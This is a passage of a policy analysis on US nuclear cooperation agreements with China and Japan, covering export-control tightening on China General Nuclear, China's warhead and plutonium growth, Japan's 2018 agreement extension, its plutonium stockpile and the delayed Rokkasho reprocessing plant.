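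Neither chamber voted on either resolution before the review period ended on July 31. The rules favored the agreement because it could take effect without a vote. In 1985 Congress had used a resolution of approval to impose conditions, which the Reagan administration accepted. Wilson and Boyle's resolution could have done the same in 2015. The new agreement entered into force on October 29, two months before the old one would have expired, with none of the conditions that senators and witnesses had proposed.

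## How US controls on China tightened while the agreement stayed in force

Congress attached no conditions to the 2015 agreement with China, but less than a month after it took effect, Congress used the annual defense act to tighten the rules on sharing nuclear know-how. The November 2015 act required the secretary of energy to notify eight congressional committees at least 14 days before authorizing a Part 810 transfer to China, and to say whether any agency had objected. The secretary also had to report every year on whether China was complying with the conditions of these authorizations. According to the Congressional Research Service's *New U.S. Policy Regarding Nuclear Exports to China* (2018), the act also gave the Office of the Director of National Intelligence a formal role in the reviews. The Trump and Biden administrations later restricted nuclear trade with China in much the same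 way, by changing the licensing rules while leaving the agreement in force.

The agreement allows these tighter controls. Under Article 2, the two countries cooperate in accordance with their own laws, regulations and license requirements. Article 3 adds that neither has to transfer technology when its own law does not permit it. Even the yearly lists of approved technologies and recipients help an exporter only after its own government has authorized the transfer. A total embargo might be hard to reconcile with Article 2, which says the two countries "shall cooperate", but no American measure has gone that far.

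### The 2018 policy

In 2016 the US government indicted China General Nuclear (CGN), a large state-owned nuclear company, and a Taiwan-born American citizen and his firm. It accused them of conspiring to help develop and produce nuclear material in China without American authorization. According to the indictment, they wanted CGN to design and make certain reactor components faster and spend less on research. The man pleaded guilty in January 2017. The alleged crime was evading the licensing rules, so the case did not depend on the 123 agreement.

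The National Security Council began reviewing nuclear exports to China in 2017. Applications were on hold during the review, and nearly 30 Part 810 requests were eventually waiting, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *DOE Announces Restrictions on Commercial Nuclear Trade with China*. The intelligence reviews, which Congress had strengthened, influenced the result. The Energy Department told the Congressional Research Service that new information, together with the CGN case, had "raised the risk level for these transactions beyond what was evident in 2015."

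Energy Secretary Rick Perry announced the new policy on October 11, 2018. The U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Measures to Prevent China’s Illegal Diversion of U.S. Civil Nuclear* (2018) attributed the policy to China's efforts to obtain nuclear technology outside the established channels. Officials also feared that China might use American technology for military purposes, including reactors on disputed islands in the South China Sea, floating power stations there, and submarine propulsion. They presented these as possible uses, not as things China had already done.

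The U.S. Department of Energy's *U.S. Policy Framework on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with China* sets a presumption of approval or denial for most exports. Officials can approve an export that has a presumption of denial only if they can enforce measures that reduce the risk enough. They still check the buyer when the presumption is approval, and can refuse the export if the risk is too great.

| Type of export | Presumption of approval | Presumption of denial |
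|---|---|---|
| Technology, under Part 810 | Extensions for technology transferred before 2018; operational safety; know-how needed to sell a commercially available item | Small light-water reactors; advanced reactors of other types; other new transfers after January 1, 2018 |
| Equipment and components, under Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses | Continuing AP1000 projects and their Chinese version, the CAP1000; standard major components for the CAP1400; small or advanced reactors if the buyer learns only to install and operate them | Components for direct competitors such as China's Hualong One reactor; unique American components for the CAP1400 |
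| Nuclear material, under commission licenses | New licenses and extensions | None for buyers other than CGN |

The policy sets a presumption of denial for exports to CGN and its affiliates in every category until the US government is satisfied with the company's response to the indictment. It also bars exports of source code and certain engineering and manufacturing techniques to anyone in China.

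The policy lets American companies keep selling many products while sharing less know-how with their customers. Letting the agreement expire in 2015 would have done roughly the opposite, blocking many sales but restricting know-how less. Licensing was therefore a better tool than expiry for critics who worried most about know-how.

The policy came late, though, as Westinghouse had agreed to transfer the AP1000 design in 2007. It also let companies extend authorizations for most technology already in China. Commission licenses stayed valid, and officials expected the "vast majority" of existing Part 810 authorizations to be unaffected. Daniel Lipman of the Nuclear Energy Institute still called the commercial impact clearly significant, because the policy shut various American technologies out of the world's largest market.

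### From one company to the whole country

In August 2019 the Commerce Department used its authority under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to put CGN and three affiliates on its Entity List, which names foreign organizations that need a special license to receive American goods. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019), each of the four had tried to obtain advanced American nuclear technology and material to divert to military use in China, or had helped such attempts.

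American officials said less in public in 2015, when Countryman would discuss the reactor pumps only in a classified session. But the finding concerns attempts to acquire technology, and the legal standard is "reasonable cause to believe." The notice does not describe the evidence or state that any diversion succeeded or that China broke the 123 agreement.

The listing covered goods that the 2018 policy did not, including what the law firm Pillsbury described as ordinary commercial and dual-use products outside the nuclear-specific controls. CGN told a Chinese newspaper that it could manage the effects (Zhang 2019, *US Blacklisting Impact Is 'Controllable,' China General Nuclear Power Says*). The listing may last a long time, because a committee of officials from several departments can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one, and no expiry date forces the committee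 to reconsider.

The Biden administration extended the controls. In September 2021 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission suspended the general license that let companies ship radioactive material and deuterium to CGN without applying for permission. Deuterium is a form of hydrogen used in some reactors and in boosted nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Suspends Nuclear Trade With Chinese Group* (2021) linked the suspension to concern about China's growing weapons program.

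Two years later the commission applied a similar rule to all of China. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Order Suspending General License Authority to Export Special Nuclear Material* (2023) requires exporters to apply for a specific license before sending uranium, plutonium or deuterium to China for nuclear use. The executive branch had asked for the change to improve oversight. At the same time, the Commerce Department introduced new license requirements for some power plant equipment, including turbines and generators, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. Neither agency banned these exports or changed the 123 agreement.

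### Nuclear parts in a trade war

In 2025 the Commerce Department went further and suspended licenses that companies already held. Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the suspensions covered parts and equipment for Chinese nuclear power plants, and two of them put the affected business at hundreds of millions of dollars. The Reuters report, which Marine Link published as *US Suspends Licenses to Ship Nuclear Plant Components to China* (2025), named Westinghouse and the measuring-instrument maker Emerson among the industry's American suppliers.

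Reuters could not determine whether the trade war was the reason, but the timing suggests it was. In the same weeks, the United States restricted exports of jet engines, chip-design software and ethane, while China limited exports of metals that American carmakers needed. A Commerce Department spokesperson said only that the department was reviewing exports of strategic significance to China.

The two governments then agreed that China would approve exports of rare earths and the United States would lift its curbs on chip software, ethane and jet engines, according to CNN. CNN did not list nuclear equipment among the items. Misra wrote for Reuters, in *US Lifts Block on Chip Software, Ethane for China Rare Earths*, that it was not immediately clear whether the nuclear suspensions had ended. Mexico Business News reported in *US Lets GE Resume Jet Engine Exports to China’s COMAC* that the United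 States was still blocking nuclear equipment.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *U.S. Policy Framework on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with China*, last reviewed in October 2025, still includes the 2018 presumptions and lists CGN's Lufeng power station as subject to the presumption of denial.

The suspensions did not affect the 123 agreement either, because exports controlled by the Commerce Department do not require one. The suspensions may not have hurt China much. The American Nuclear Society's *Comments on U.S. nuclear export controls on China* (2025) cites an analyst affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences who argues that American curbs on chips have "real teeth" but those on nuclear exports do not, because China has replaced so many imported parts. A Chinese analyst has reason to play down American pressure, but the claim fits what Westinghouse expected in 2015, when it had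 already agreed to let Chinese companies take over more of the work.

### The unfinished consent to reprocess

None of these measures dealt with spent fuel already in China. US consent to reprocessing that fuel still depended on further arrangements, and it is unclear whether the two governments have made them. According to the Congressional Research Service, they made none under the 1985 agreement.

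To conclude such arrangements, the energy secretary would have to publish a finding and report to Congress, so there would be a public record. Kerr and Nikitin's September 2026 primer gives Japan and India as examples, but this does not rule out an arrangement with China.

If the arrangements are not in place, China needs US consent to reprocess fuel from its four Westinghouse reactors. If they are, China can reprocess the fuel under their terms, and the United States could not withdraw its consent by refusing new export licenses.

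### The arsenal since 2015

In 2015, when China had about 250 warheads, the Congressional Research Service did not expect its arsenal to grow significantly in the near future. By mid-2024 the Pentagon counted more than 600, about 400 more than in 2019, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The 2024 DOD China Military Power Report*. In its next annual report, released in December 2025, the Pentagon put the number in the "low 600s" through 2024 and still expected more than 1,000 by 2030 (Erickson, 2025). Citing the same report, the Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) wrote that warhead production had slowed. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026) gives the latest independent estimate, about 620 warheads, with more in production.

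The forecast held for roughly four years, which may be all that "near future" meant, but the agreement runs for 30. American officials have had trouble making predictions even over shorter periods. *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider, 2026) quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, as saying in 2025 that China had "outpaced every previous estimate that we've made."

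The growth also weakens the argument that China already had enough plutonium. At 4 kilograms each, 620 warheads would need about 2.5 tonnes, while the Congressional Research Service put China's military stock at 1.8 tonnes in 2015. Later independent estimates are nearer 2.9 tonnes, enough for about 725 warheads but not for 1,000. Chinese designs may use less than 4 kilograms, so these figures do not prove a shortage, but China plausibly has a reason to produce more.

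### Fast reactors and missing declarations

China has been building reactors that could supply plutonium for weapons. It began constructing two CFR-600 fast reactors at Xiapu, on the Fujian coast, in 2017 and 2020, and satellite images suggested that the first was running by late 2023. Operators can surround a fast reactor's core with a blanket of uranium-238, some of which turns into plutonium as it absorbs escaping neutrons. This plutonium is much better suited to weapons than the plutonium in ordinary spent fuel. Independent analysts have estimated that one CFR-600 could produce more than 100 kilograms of it a year, enough for at least 25 warheads at 4 kilograms each.

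China would also need to reprocess the blankets. It has a small pilot plant in Gansu province and has been building two larger plants there, each designed for about 200 tonnes of spent fuel a year. Each of the larger plants could separate about 2 tonnes of plutonium a year from ordinary power reactor fuel. The French-supplied plant where Countryman expected American-obligated fuel to go was a separate project, and negotiations over it went on for years without a construction contract.

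Outsiders also know less about China's civilian plutonium than they did in 2015. China and eight other countries agreed in 1997 to declare their civilian plutonium to the IAEA every year. In its last public declaration, for 2016, China reported about 40 kilograms of separated plutonium. It has not publicly explained why it stopped. The 123 agreement cannot fill this gap, because the annual inventories the United States may request cover only material subject to the agreement.

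In its 2023 report on China's military, the Pentagon judged that China probably intended to use its new fast reactors and reprocessing plants to make plutonium for weapons. Chinese officials describe both as civilian projects. No government has published evidence that China has moved civilian plutonium into its weapons program, and nobody outside China can say how much plutonium the new plants have separated. According to *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* (Korda, 2026), the Pentagon's 2025 report concentrates on new information instead of repeating older assessments. The Pentagon has therefore not necessarily withdrawn an earlier judgment that the 2025 report leaves out.

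The United States has little legal control over these projects. The CFR-600s are Chinese designs, and Russia supplied the fuel for the first one. A stricter clause on reprocessing American-obligated fuel would not have applied to them.

### Did the 30-year term matter?

The case against such a long agreement is that it committed the United States to terms based partly on a mistaken forecast. Sokolski's center had warned that China might want to expand its arsenal faster while the agreement was in force, and China did so within five years. American officials wrote the terms of the consent to reprocess when China had about 250 warheads. The agreement still has almost 19 years to run, and the United States cannot make those terms stricter unless China agrees.

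Harm from the agreement is harder to identify, because there is no public evidence that American fuel or reactors contributed to the growth in China's arsenal. The agreement did not stop the United States from cutting off CGN or refusing to share new technology, and it kept useful conditions in force, including the annual inventories.

If the agreement had had a ten-year term, it would have expired in October 2025, a few months after Washington suspended the licenses for nuclear parts. Expiry alone would not have tightened the conditions on the four Westinghouse reactors. To tighten them, American negotiators would have needed China to accept a stricter replacement, and by then China depended less on American suppliers than it had in 2015.

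Licensing still cannot fully replace renegotiation. It can prevent future transfers, but it cannot recover the AP1000 design or require China to resume declaring its plutonium. Washington can also easily use it for purposes other than nonproliferation. If Washington suspends nuclear licenses during a dispute over rare earths, Chinese officials may reasonably doubt that better nonproliferation behavior would restore them.

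The agreement's long term seems to have done little damage, mainly because it never obliged the United States to approve exports. The most likely harm is that the United States lost a chance to reconsider its consent to reprocessing. Either government can propose an amendment at any time, but China has little reason to accept a stricter one unless the United States offers something in return, such as looser licensing.

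## Japan's automatic extension in 2018 and its plutonium stockpile

Japan's consent to reprocess American-obligated fuel has been in effect since July 1988, while China's may still not have taken effect. When the first 30 years of Japan's agreement ended in July 2018, neither government asked to change it, although Japan by then owned about 47 tonnes of separated plutonium and had only four operating reactors that could use it. Washington separately asked Tokyo to reduce the stockpile.

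### Advance consent for 30 years

The advance consent is based on Article 11 of the 1987 US-Japan *Agreement for Cooperation*, which calls for separate arrangements on a "long-term, predictable and reliable basis." These arrangements cover reprocessing used fuel, storing separated plutonium and transferring it to other countries. A Japanese utility could therefore plan to ship used fuel to Europe and bring the plutonium home in new fuel without seeking US approval at each step. An implementing agreement contains the consent and lets either government suspend it only in exceptional cases, such as a serious breach of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

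*Make US-Japanese nuclear cooperation stable again* (Gilinsky and Sokolski, 2018), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, explains the American decision. Victor Gilinsky is a former member of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and Henry Sokolski had testified on the China agreement. They write that Japan insisted it needed plutonium for a future generation of fast breeder reactors. The United States had already let the Euratom countries reprocess, and President Reagan did not want to treat Japan worse than other close allies. In 1982 Under Secretary of State Richard Kennedy told the Senate that the United States would not hold back reprocessing in countries with advanced nuclear programs where it posed no proliferation risk. The consent covered reprocessing at British and French plants and at any plant Japan might build.

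When American officials judge whether reprocessing would significantly increase the risk of proliferation, U.S. law requires them to give the most weight to whether the United States would learn of a diversion well before the country reprocessing the fuel could turn the material into a bomb. Gilinsky and Sokolski recount that GAO doubted a single finding in 1988 could apply this test to the next 30 years of reprocessing. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee urged the administration to renegotiate, but the administration refused.

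Gilinsky and Sokolski argue that separated plutonium can never pass the "timely warning" test, because a technically advanced country that had prepared in secret could probably arm weapons within weeks. They say the Reagan administration got around this by treating its confidence in Japan as a substitute for warning. That stretches the phrase "timely warning", but it has some basis in the provision as a whole, since the Act makes warning the foremost consideration and leaves room for others.

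### A deadline without a negotiation

In October 2017, nine months before the agreement's term ended, US Deputy Energy Secretary Dan Brouillette told journalists in Tokyo that there were no grounds for renegotiating it, according to Nikkei Asian Review's *US to extend nuclear cooperation deal with Japan*. In January 2018, the last month in which either government could give notice to end the agreement in July, a State Department spokesperson said that the United States did not intend to cancel it or seek a new one. Japan did not want changes either, according to Nikkei Asian Review's *Japan and US to extend civilian nuclear pact*.

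Either government could have asked for changes without putting the agreement at risk. Article 16 lets either one request consultations on an amendment or a replacement, and the existing text stays in force during those talks. Only a written notice of termination can end the agreement. The two governments therefore had political reasons for not asking.

Japan had little reason to seek a new text. It already had better terms than any other country without nuclear weapons, and renegotiation was more likely to worsen those terms than improve them. Nikkei reported that without the agreement, Japan would have needed separate American approvals for each part of its recycling program, which would effectively have crippled the program. At the end of 2025, about 150 of the 213 tonnes of plutonium in Japan were subject to the US agreement, according to Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority. Nearly all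 of this was still inside spent fuel.

The American reasons are less well documented. Senior Obama officials had expressed misgivings about Japan's plutonium, but the Nikkei reporters found no such objections in the Trump administration. A new agreement would also have gone to Congress, where the old dispute over warning time could have resumed. South Korea, which had settled for much less in 2015, would have studied any new grant of consent to Japan. By letting the agreement extend automatically, Washington avoided both problems and gained the right to leave on six months' notice, which it had lacked for 30 years.

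That right worried Foreign Minister Taro Kono. In June 2018 he called nuclear cooperation with the United States "unstable." On July 17, the day the extension began, he told reporters that Japan had to reduce its plutonium to keep the agreement stable, according to the Associated Press (2018). Negotiators had written the termination clause in 1987, though the news agency described it as a new condition. Neither side could use it until the first 30 years were over.

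Kono was right that Japan had lost a guarantee. The loss mattered less in practice, because termination would have damaged the US-Japan alliance and American suppliers, and might not have cancelled US consent to reprocessing. Kono had also criticized Japan's reprocessing program for years, so he had his own reasons for telling the industry that its position was insecure.

### How the plutonium accumulated

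Japan's utilities signed reprocessing contracts with Britain and France in the 1970s, when governments expected uranium to become scarce. A fast breeder reactor can produce more plutonium than it consumes, but needs plutonium to start. The European plants separated the plutonium as agreed, but the breeders meant to use it never entered commercial service.

Monju, Japan's prototype breeder reactor, first sustained a chain reaction in 1994. In December 1995 its sodium coolant leaked and caught fire, and the reactor hardly ran again before the government decided in 2016 to scrap it. The Associated Press traced most of the stockpile to this failure, although Monju alone was too small to have used that much plutonium. The government had expected to follow it with a fleet of commercial breeders, which would have used more.

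Utilities then turned to ordinary reactors. These can burn plutonium in mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel, a blend of plutonium and uranium oxides that usually fills up to a third of the core. The first Japanese reactor began commercial use of MOX in 2009. Two years later an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at Fukushima, and Japan shut down all its reactors. By mid-2018 nine had restarted, four of which could use MOX, according to WISE International, an antinuclear group. Yamaguchi (2026) reported in *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws* that 15 of the 54 reactors Japan had before the disaster had restarted by June 2026.

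When the agreement reached its thirtieth anniversary, the most recent official count of Japan's plutonium was for the end of 2017. *Japan's new policy on its plutonium stockpile* (Suzuki and Takubo, 2018) gives the total as 47.3 tonnes, with 10.5 tonnes in Japan, 21.2 in Britain and 15.5 in France.

The stock in Britain has been the hardest to reduce. Britain closed its MOX fuel plant in 2011, so the plutonium there cannot return to Japan as fuel unless someone builds a new plant or moves the material to France. Citizens' Nuclear Information Center's *Japan's Separated Plutonium Inventory* records that Britain allocated another 393 kilograms to Japan in 2017, even though it had already finished reprocessing Japan's fuel. British officials attributed the increase to calculations about material in the plant.

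### The figure of 6,000 bombs

News reports in 2018 often said that Japan had enough plutonium for about 6,000 bombs. That number comes from dividing Japan's 47.3 tonnes by 8 kilograms per bomb, an IAEA figure that allows for losses in manufacturing a first weapon. Gilinsky and Sokolski calculated nearly 9,000 bombs from a slightly smaller stockpile, which implies about 5 kilograms each.

More than three-quarters of the plutonium was in Europe, so neither number is a good measure of what Japan could do quickly. A Japanese government that decided to build weapons could not expect Britain or France to send that plutonium. The 10.5 tonnes in Japan would have been enough for about 1,300 bombs at 8 kilograms each. That is still far more than any conceivable Japanese arsenal would need, so the exact amount assumed per bomb does not matter much.

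The Associated Press wrongly called the stockpile "weapons-grade." Weapons-grade plutonium is usually at least 93 percent plutonium-239. In Japan's stockpile, plutonium-239 and plutonium-241, the isotopes that fission readily in ordinary reactors, together make up only about 66 percent, according to figures from Japan's Cabinet Office in *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026).

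Most of the rest is plutonium-240, which constantly gives off neutrons that can start the chain reaction before the bomb is fully compressed. The bomb then blows apart early and releases less energy. Reactor-grade plutonium also produces more heat and radiation, which makes a weapon harder to design and handle. Some supporters of recycling conclude that nobody would use reactor-grade plutonium in a weapon.

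The US Department of Energy rejected that conclusion in 1997. It found that even a simple design using reactor-grade plutonium would reliably produce an explosion of one to a few kilotons, and that an advanced nuclear state could make weapons comparable to those made with weapons-grade material. The United States had also tested a device in 1962 using plutonium it described as reactor-grade, though it has never published the exact composition. The isotopes would make a Japanese weapon harder to design, and a government planning an arsenal from the start would choose better material, but Japan's engineers could probably overcome these difficulties. The IAEA applies the same 8-kilogram figure to both grades.

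Officials at Japan's reprocessing plants told the Associated Press that safeguards and close monitoring eliminate any risk. Japan's record is good, and in June 2026 the IAEA again concluded that all nuclear material in the country had remained in peaceful use. Japan's accounts for 2025 show a discrepancy of 3.2 kilograms in the 3.8 tonnes of plutonium at its reprocessing plants, which can come from measurement errors or powder sticking to equipment. At a plant separating 8 tonnes a year, a 1 percent error would be 80 kilograms.

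Japan is also unusual among countries without nuclear weapons in having a large stock of separated plutonium. Germany, Belgium and Switzerland report their civilian plutonium under the same guidelines, and by the end of 2024 they had almost no separated plutonium left at home. Britain had about 141 tonnes and France about 114, but both have nuclear weapons.

### The American request and the policy of July 2018

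In June 2018, a few weeks before the extension, the State Department and the National Security Council asked Japan to reduce its plutonium stockpile. WISE International, citing Nikkei, quotes a Japanese government source who promised to respond in good faith but said power companies would have to help and it would take time. Any understanding was unlikely to become part of the agreement.

The timing had much to do with North Korea. President Trump met Kim Jong Un in Singapore in June 2018, and Washington wanted the North to give up its weapons and the plants that supplied them. On July 3 Japan's cabinet approved an energy plan that promised tighter control of plutonium. Two days later Japan's Atomic Energy Commission endorsed a white paper with a similar call, which the Associated Press described as an apparent response to American pressure.

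The commission issued its full policy on July 31, two weeks after the extension began. Its previous principles, the Japan Atomic Energy Commission's *Basic Principles for the Utilization of Plutonium in Japan* (2003), concentrated on transparency. Suzuki and Takubo point out that the new document was the first to state that Japan would reduce the stockpile. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission's *The Basic Principles on Japan's Utilization of Plutonium* (2018) set out five measures:

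1. The government will approve reprocessing only to the extent that reactors need plutonium for MOX fuel, and will make sure that they use the fuel.
2. It will instruct companies to balance supply and demand and keep working stocks to a minimum.
3. It will work to reduce the plutonium overseas, partly by getting utilities to cooperate.
4. It will consider all options, including disposal, for research plutonium that has no immediate use.
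5. It will promote more storage for spent fuel.

The policy also says that the stockpile should not rise above "the current level," which was about 47 tonnes. But that limit depends on the success of the five measures, and the policy sets no target or date for reducing the stockpile. The approval of reprocessing plans is its strongest part, because a Japanese law lets the government refuse a plan that would separate too much plutonium.

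American pressure probably influenced the wording and the timing, but Japan remained committed to reprocessing and to opening a large new plant. The government also could not guarantee a reduction that relied on reactors, because utilities had to obtain fuel from Europe, the regulator had to approve their reactors, and local governments usually had to agree to restarts.

### What has happened to the stockpile

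The government's annual reports give the following amounts, in tonnes. Totals may differ slightly because of rounding.

| End of year | In Japan | Abroad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 10.5 | 36.7 | 47.3 |
| 2018 | 9.0 | 36.7 | 45.7 |
| 2019 | 8.9 | 36.6 | 45.5 |
| 2020 | 8.9 | 37.2 | 46.1 |
| 2021 | 9.3 | 36.5 | 45.8 |
| 2022 | 9.3 | 35.9 | 45.1 |
| 2023 | 8.6 | 35.8 | 44.5 |
| 2024 | 8.6 | 35.8 | 44.4 |
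| 2025 | 9.9 | 34.5 | 44.4 |

Japan has kept its plutonium stockpile below the 2017 level since then and has cut it by about 2.9 tonnes, or 6 percent. More than half of that reduction came in 2018. The policy issued at the end of that July cannot explain much of it, because fuel takes years to order and manufacture, and a shipment of MOX fuel from France had already reached the Takahama power station in 2017.

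Reactors have used little plutonium since then, about 1.5 tonnes in the six years from 2020 to 2025. Citizens' Nuclear Information Center's *State of Separated Plutonium* (2025) shows that they loaded none in 2020, about 0.2 tonnes in 2021, about 0.6 tonnes in each of the next two years, and none in 2024 or 2025. Japan's total stockpile rose in 2020 because its allocation in Britain had grown again, and fell by 0.1 tonnes, after rounding, in 2024.

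The amount of plutonium inside Japan rose by about 1.3 tonnes, or 15 percent, in 2025, although the total did not change. The increase came from 32 MOX fuel assemblies that Kansai Electric, the owner of Takahama, brought back from France. Reactors can't burn the plutonium held in France until it is shipped to Japan, but each shipment increases the stock that a Japanese government could reach until the fuel is burned.

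A shortage of MOX fuel explains much of the low consumption. Two MOX reactors at Takahama and one each at Ikata and Genkai in western Japan could use about 2.1 tonnes of plutonium a year in total, according to a planning document before the Atomic Energy Commission. But at the end of 2025 the owners of the Ikata and Genkai reactors held no fresh MOX fuel. Two other utilities had about 0.4 tonnes of plutonium in MOX fuel at reactors that could not yet burn it.

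Japan has made even less progress in using its research plutonium. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency's *Research and Development Purpose Plutonium Utilization Plan* (2026) lists 3.6 tonnes with no scheduled use through March 2029. The agency intends it for Joyo, a small experimental fast reactor that would use about 0.1 tonnes a year. At that rate the stock would last about 36 years. In April 2026 the agency postponed Joyo's restart for a second time and did not expect to announce a new date before the end of the year (Jiji Press' *JAEA Postpones Restart of Fast Reactor Joyo Again* (2026)). Japan maintains that it holds no plutonium without a specific purpose, but for this material the purpose is mostly nominal. The 2018 policy already allows the government to consider disposal instead.

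### Rokkasho's output and schedule

Whether the stockpile keeps shrinking depends mostly on the reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, in Aomori Prefecture in northern Japan. Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, which the utilities own, began building it in 1993. At full capacity it could process 800 tonnes of spent fuel and separate up to about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. A second plant on the site is supposed to turn the plutonium into MOX fuel.

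The Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026) reviewed the companies' plans in March 2026 and expected the following amounts. Japanese fiscal years begin in April, so fiscal 2026 ends in March 2027.

| Fiscal year | Plutonium separated (tonnes) | Plutonium used (tonnes) | Stockpile at the end of the year (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0 | 0.7 | 43.7 |
| 2027 | Up to 0.6 | 0.7 | 43.6 |
| 2028 | Up to 1.4 | 0 | Up to 45.0 |

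Under this plan, the stockpile would be larger in March 2029 than it is now, though still below the 2017 level. The commission called the increase temporary because plutonium takes about four years to get from the reprocessing plant, through fuel manufacture, to a power station. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026), the companies plan to make their first MOX fuel in fiscal 2030, using 2.0 tonnes of plutonium. They hope to separate the same amount by March 2029.

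The match is less reassuring than it looks, because Japan already had 3.8 tonnes of plutonium at its reprocessing plants at the end of 2025, mostly as powder for making fuel. The fuel plant could probably start with that. The government's own rule is that reprocessing must follow the needs of reactors. If it applies this rule strictly, it has a good reason to delay separating more plutonium until the fuel plant starts using the existing powder.

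Higher output would add more to the stockpile. In fiscal 2030 the company plans to process 400 tonnes of fuel, half the plant's capacity, and separate 3.2 tonnes of plutonium. Even if the four MOX reactors used their full 2.1 tonnes a year, the stockpile would grow by 1.1 tonnes a year. Starting from 45.0 tonnes, it would pass the 2017 level in about two years. If the plant separated 8 tonnes a year, the stockpile would pass that level in less than five months.

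Japan could avoid this by getting many more reactors to use MOX or by running Rokkasho far below its capacity. The utilities' federation estimated in 2018 that 16 to 18 reactors would be enough to keep the stockpile from rising, which is roughly the number needed to use 8 tonnes at half a tonne per reactor. With only the present four reactors, the 2018 policy would allow Rokkasho to produce about a quarter of its maximum output, and each kilogram would cost much more because the plant's fixed expenses would hardly fall.

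So far, construction delays have prevented the conflict. In its July 2018 policy, the commission expected Rokkasho to be complete in the first half of fiscal 2021. In August 2024, the company postponed completion for the 27th time, to the end of March 2027. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant delayed until at least 2027* (2024), the company needed more time for a review of the ground model behind the plant's earthquake-resistant design, and Japan's nuclear regulator worried that the schedule was driving the project.

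Officials disagreed in 2026 about whether the new deadline was realistic. Aomori's governor, Soichiro Miyashita, said the plant "will definitely be delayed" again, while the government's chief spokesman, Minoru Kihara, said the date had not changed (Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026)). The company finished explaining its design to the regulator on June 8, more than half a year late. Kyodo News reported that the company needed another three or four months to prepare an amended application, and that it was unclear when the review would end. Two weeks later, Kansai Electric told Fukui Prefecture, which hosts its reactors, that the target was still March 2027.

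On September 7 the regulator's review team was still telling the company to continue preparing the amended application. The company must also get the design approved, revise its operating safety rules, complete inspections and train staff for severe accidents. It plans to do some of this work in parallel, and utilities have sent about 120 employees to help, according to the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum. Even so, a 28th delay looks very likely. Since 2018 these delays have probably limited the stockpile more than the plutonium policy has.

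### The proposal to end reprocessing

Gilinsky and Sokolski want Japan to abandon Rokkasho. They argue that the first step in dealing with a stockpile that has no outlet is to stop adding to it. They accept that the decision is Japan's, but they want Washington to say clearly that it favors closure. They also want future 123 agreements to rule out reprocessing, so that the policy would be general and not single out Japan.

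Critics of Japanese reprocessing have a stronger case now than when the United States consented to it. In the 1980s Japan could reasonably claim that refusal would damage its energy plans, because it expected to build breeder reactors. It never built a commercial one, and stopping reprocessing would now save money. WISE International cites an estimate of 2.9 trillion yen, about $26 billion in 2018, for building the Rokkasho reprocessing plant, and a 2011 estimate by Japan's Atomic Energy Commission of 11.7 trillion yen for building it and running it for 40 years. Japan cannot recover what it has already spent, so only the costs of finishing, operating and eventually dismantling the plant matter for the decision. Dismantling would cost more once spent fuel had contaminated the whole building.

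Even the commission's past view of the economics is disputed. In August 2025 Tatsujiro Suzuki, a former vice chairman of the commission who wrote the 2018 analysis with Takubo, told the Asahi newspaper that the commission itself had found reprocessing inferior on cost, safety and nonproliferation. The commission's chairman, Mitsuru Uesaka, called this a factual error at a public meeting on August 5, citing a June 2012 report by a subcommittee that Suzuki had led.

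The proposal for a general American policy against reprocessing has fared badly. In 2018, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo's opposition to reprocessing in Saudi Arabia encouraged Gilinsky and Sokolski, but the 2026 Saudi agreement dropped the demand that the country forgo it. If the United States now asked Japan to close Rokkasho, it would seem to be singling out an ally with an excellent safeguards record.

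Japan mainly replies that the fuel cycle supports its energy security. The country imports almost all its fossil fuels, as the Japan Atomic Energy Commission's *Plutonium Utilization in Japan* (2017) stressed. A government white paper repeated the argument in June 2026, during a crisis in the Middle East, saying the fuel cycle is important for using nuclear power over the long term and relying less on foreign resources (Jiji Press' *Japan White Paper Highlights Importance of Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2026)).

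The argument is valid, but the gain is modest without breeder reactors. Recycling plutonium once in ordinary reactors typically saves about 10 to 15 percent of fresh uranium. Utilities could also store several years' supply of uranium fuel, which is compact, at much lower cost than recycling. Japan could reduce its dependence on foreign enrichment by enriching more uranium itself, which the 1988 agreement allows. At the start of 2026, the Rokkasho enrichment plant was running only one of its seven centrifuge cascades, and Japan still imported most of its enrichment, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Japan's Nuclear Fuel Cycle*.

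The government also expects reprocessing to make waste easier to bury. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission's *Outlook for the Nuclear Fuel Cycle toward the Next Generation* estimates that it would cut the volume of high-level waste to about a quarter, and that the waste would become no more hazardous than natural uranium in about 8,000 years instead of 100,000. These benefits depend on what happens to spent MOX fuel, which is hotter and contains more plutonium than ordinary spent fuel. Japan has no commercial plant to reprocess it. Utilities plan to begin sending spent fuel to France in fiscal 2027 for a demonstration.

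Japan's most immediate reason to continue reprocessing is that its power stations are running out of room for spent fuel. The cooling pool of the No. 6 reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear power station, was 88 percent full in June 2026, and three power stations were expected to run out of pool space within five years. The Rokkasho reprocessing plant is supposed to take their fuel. If Japan gave up reprocessing, it would also have to deal with the spent fuel already at Rokkasho, which contains most of the roughly 27 tonnes of plutonium in spent fuel at Japan's reprocessing plants. Aomori prefecture accepted that fuel for reprocessing and has never agreed to store it permanently. In a 1998 memorandum with the prefecture, the plant's operator promised to take measures, including removing the fuel, if reprocessing became extremely difficult.

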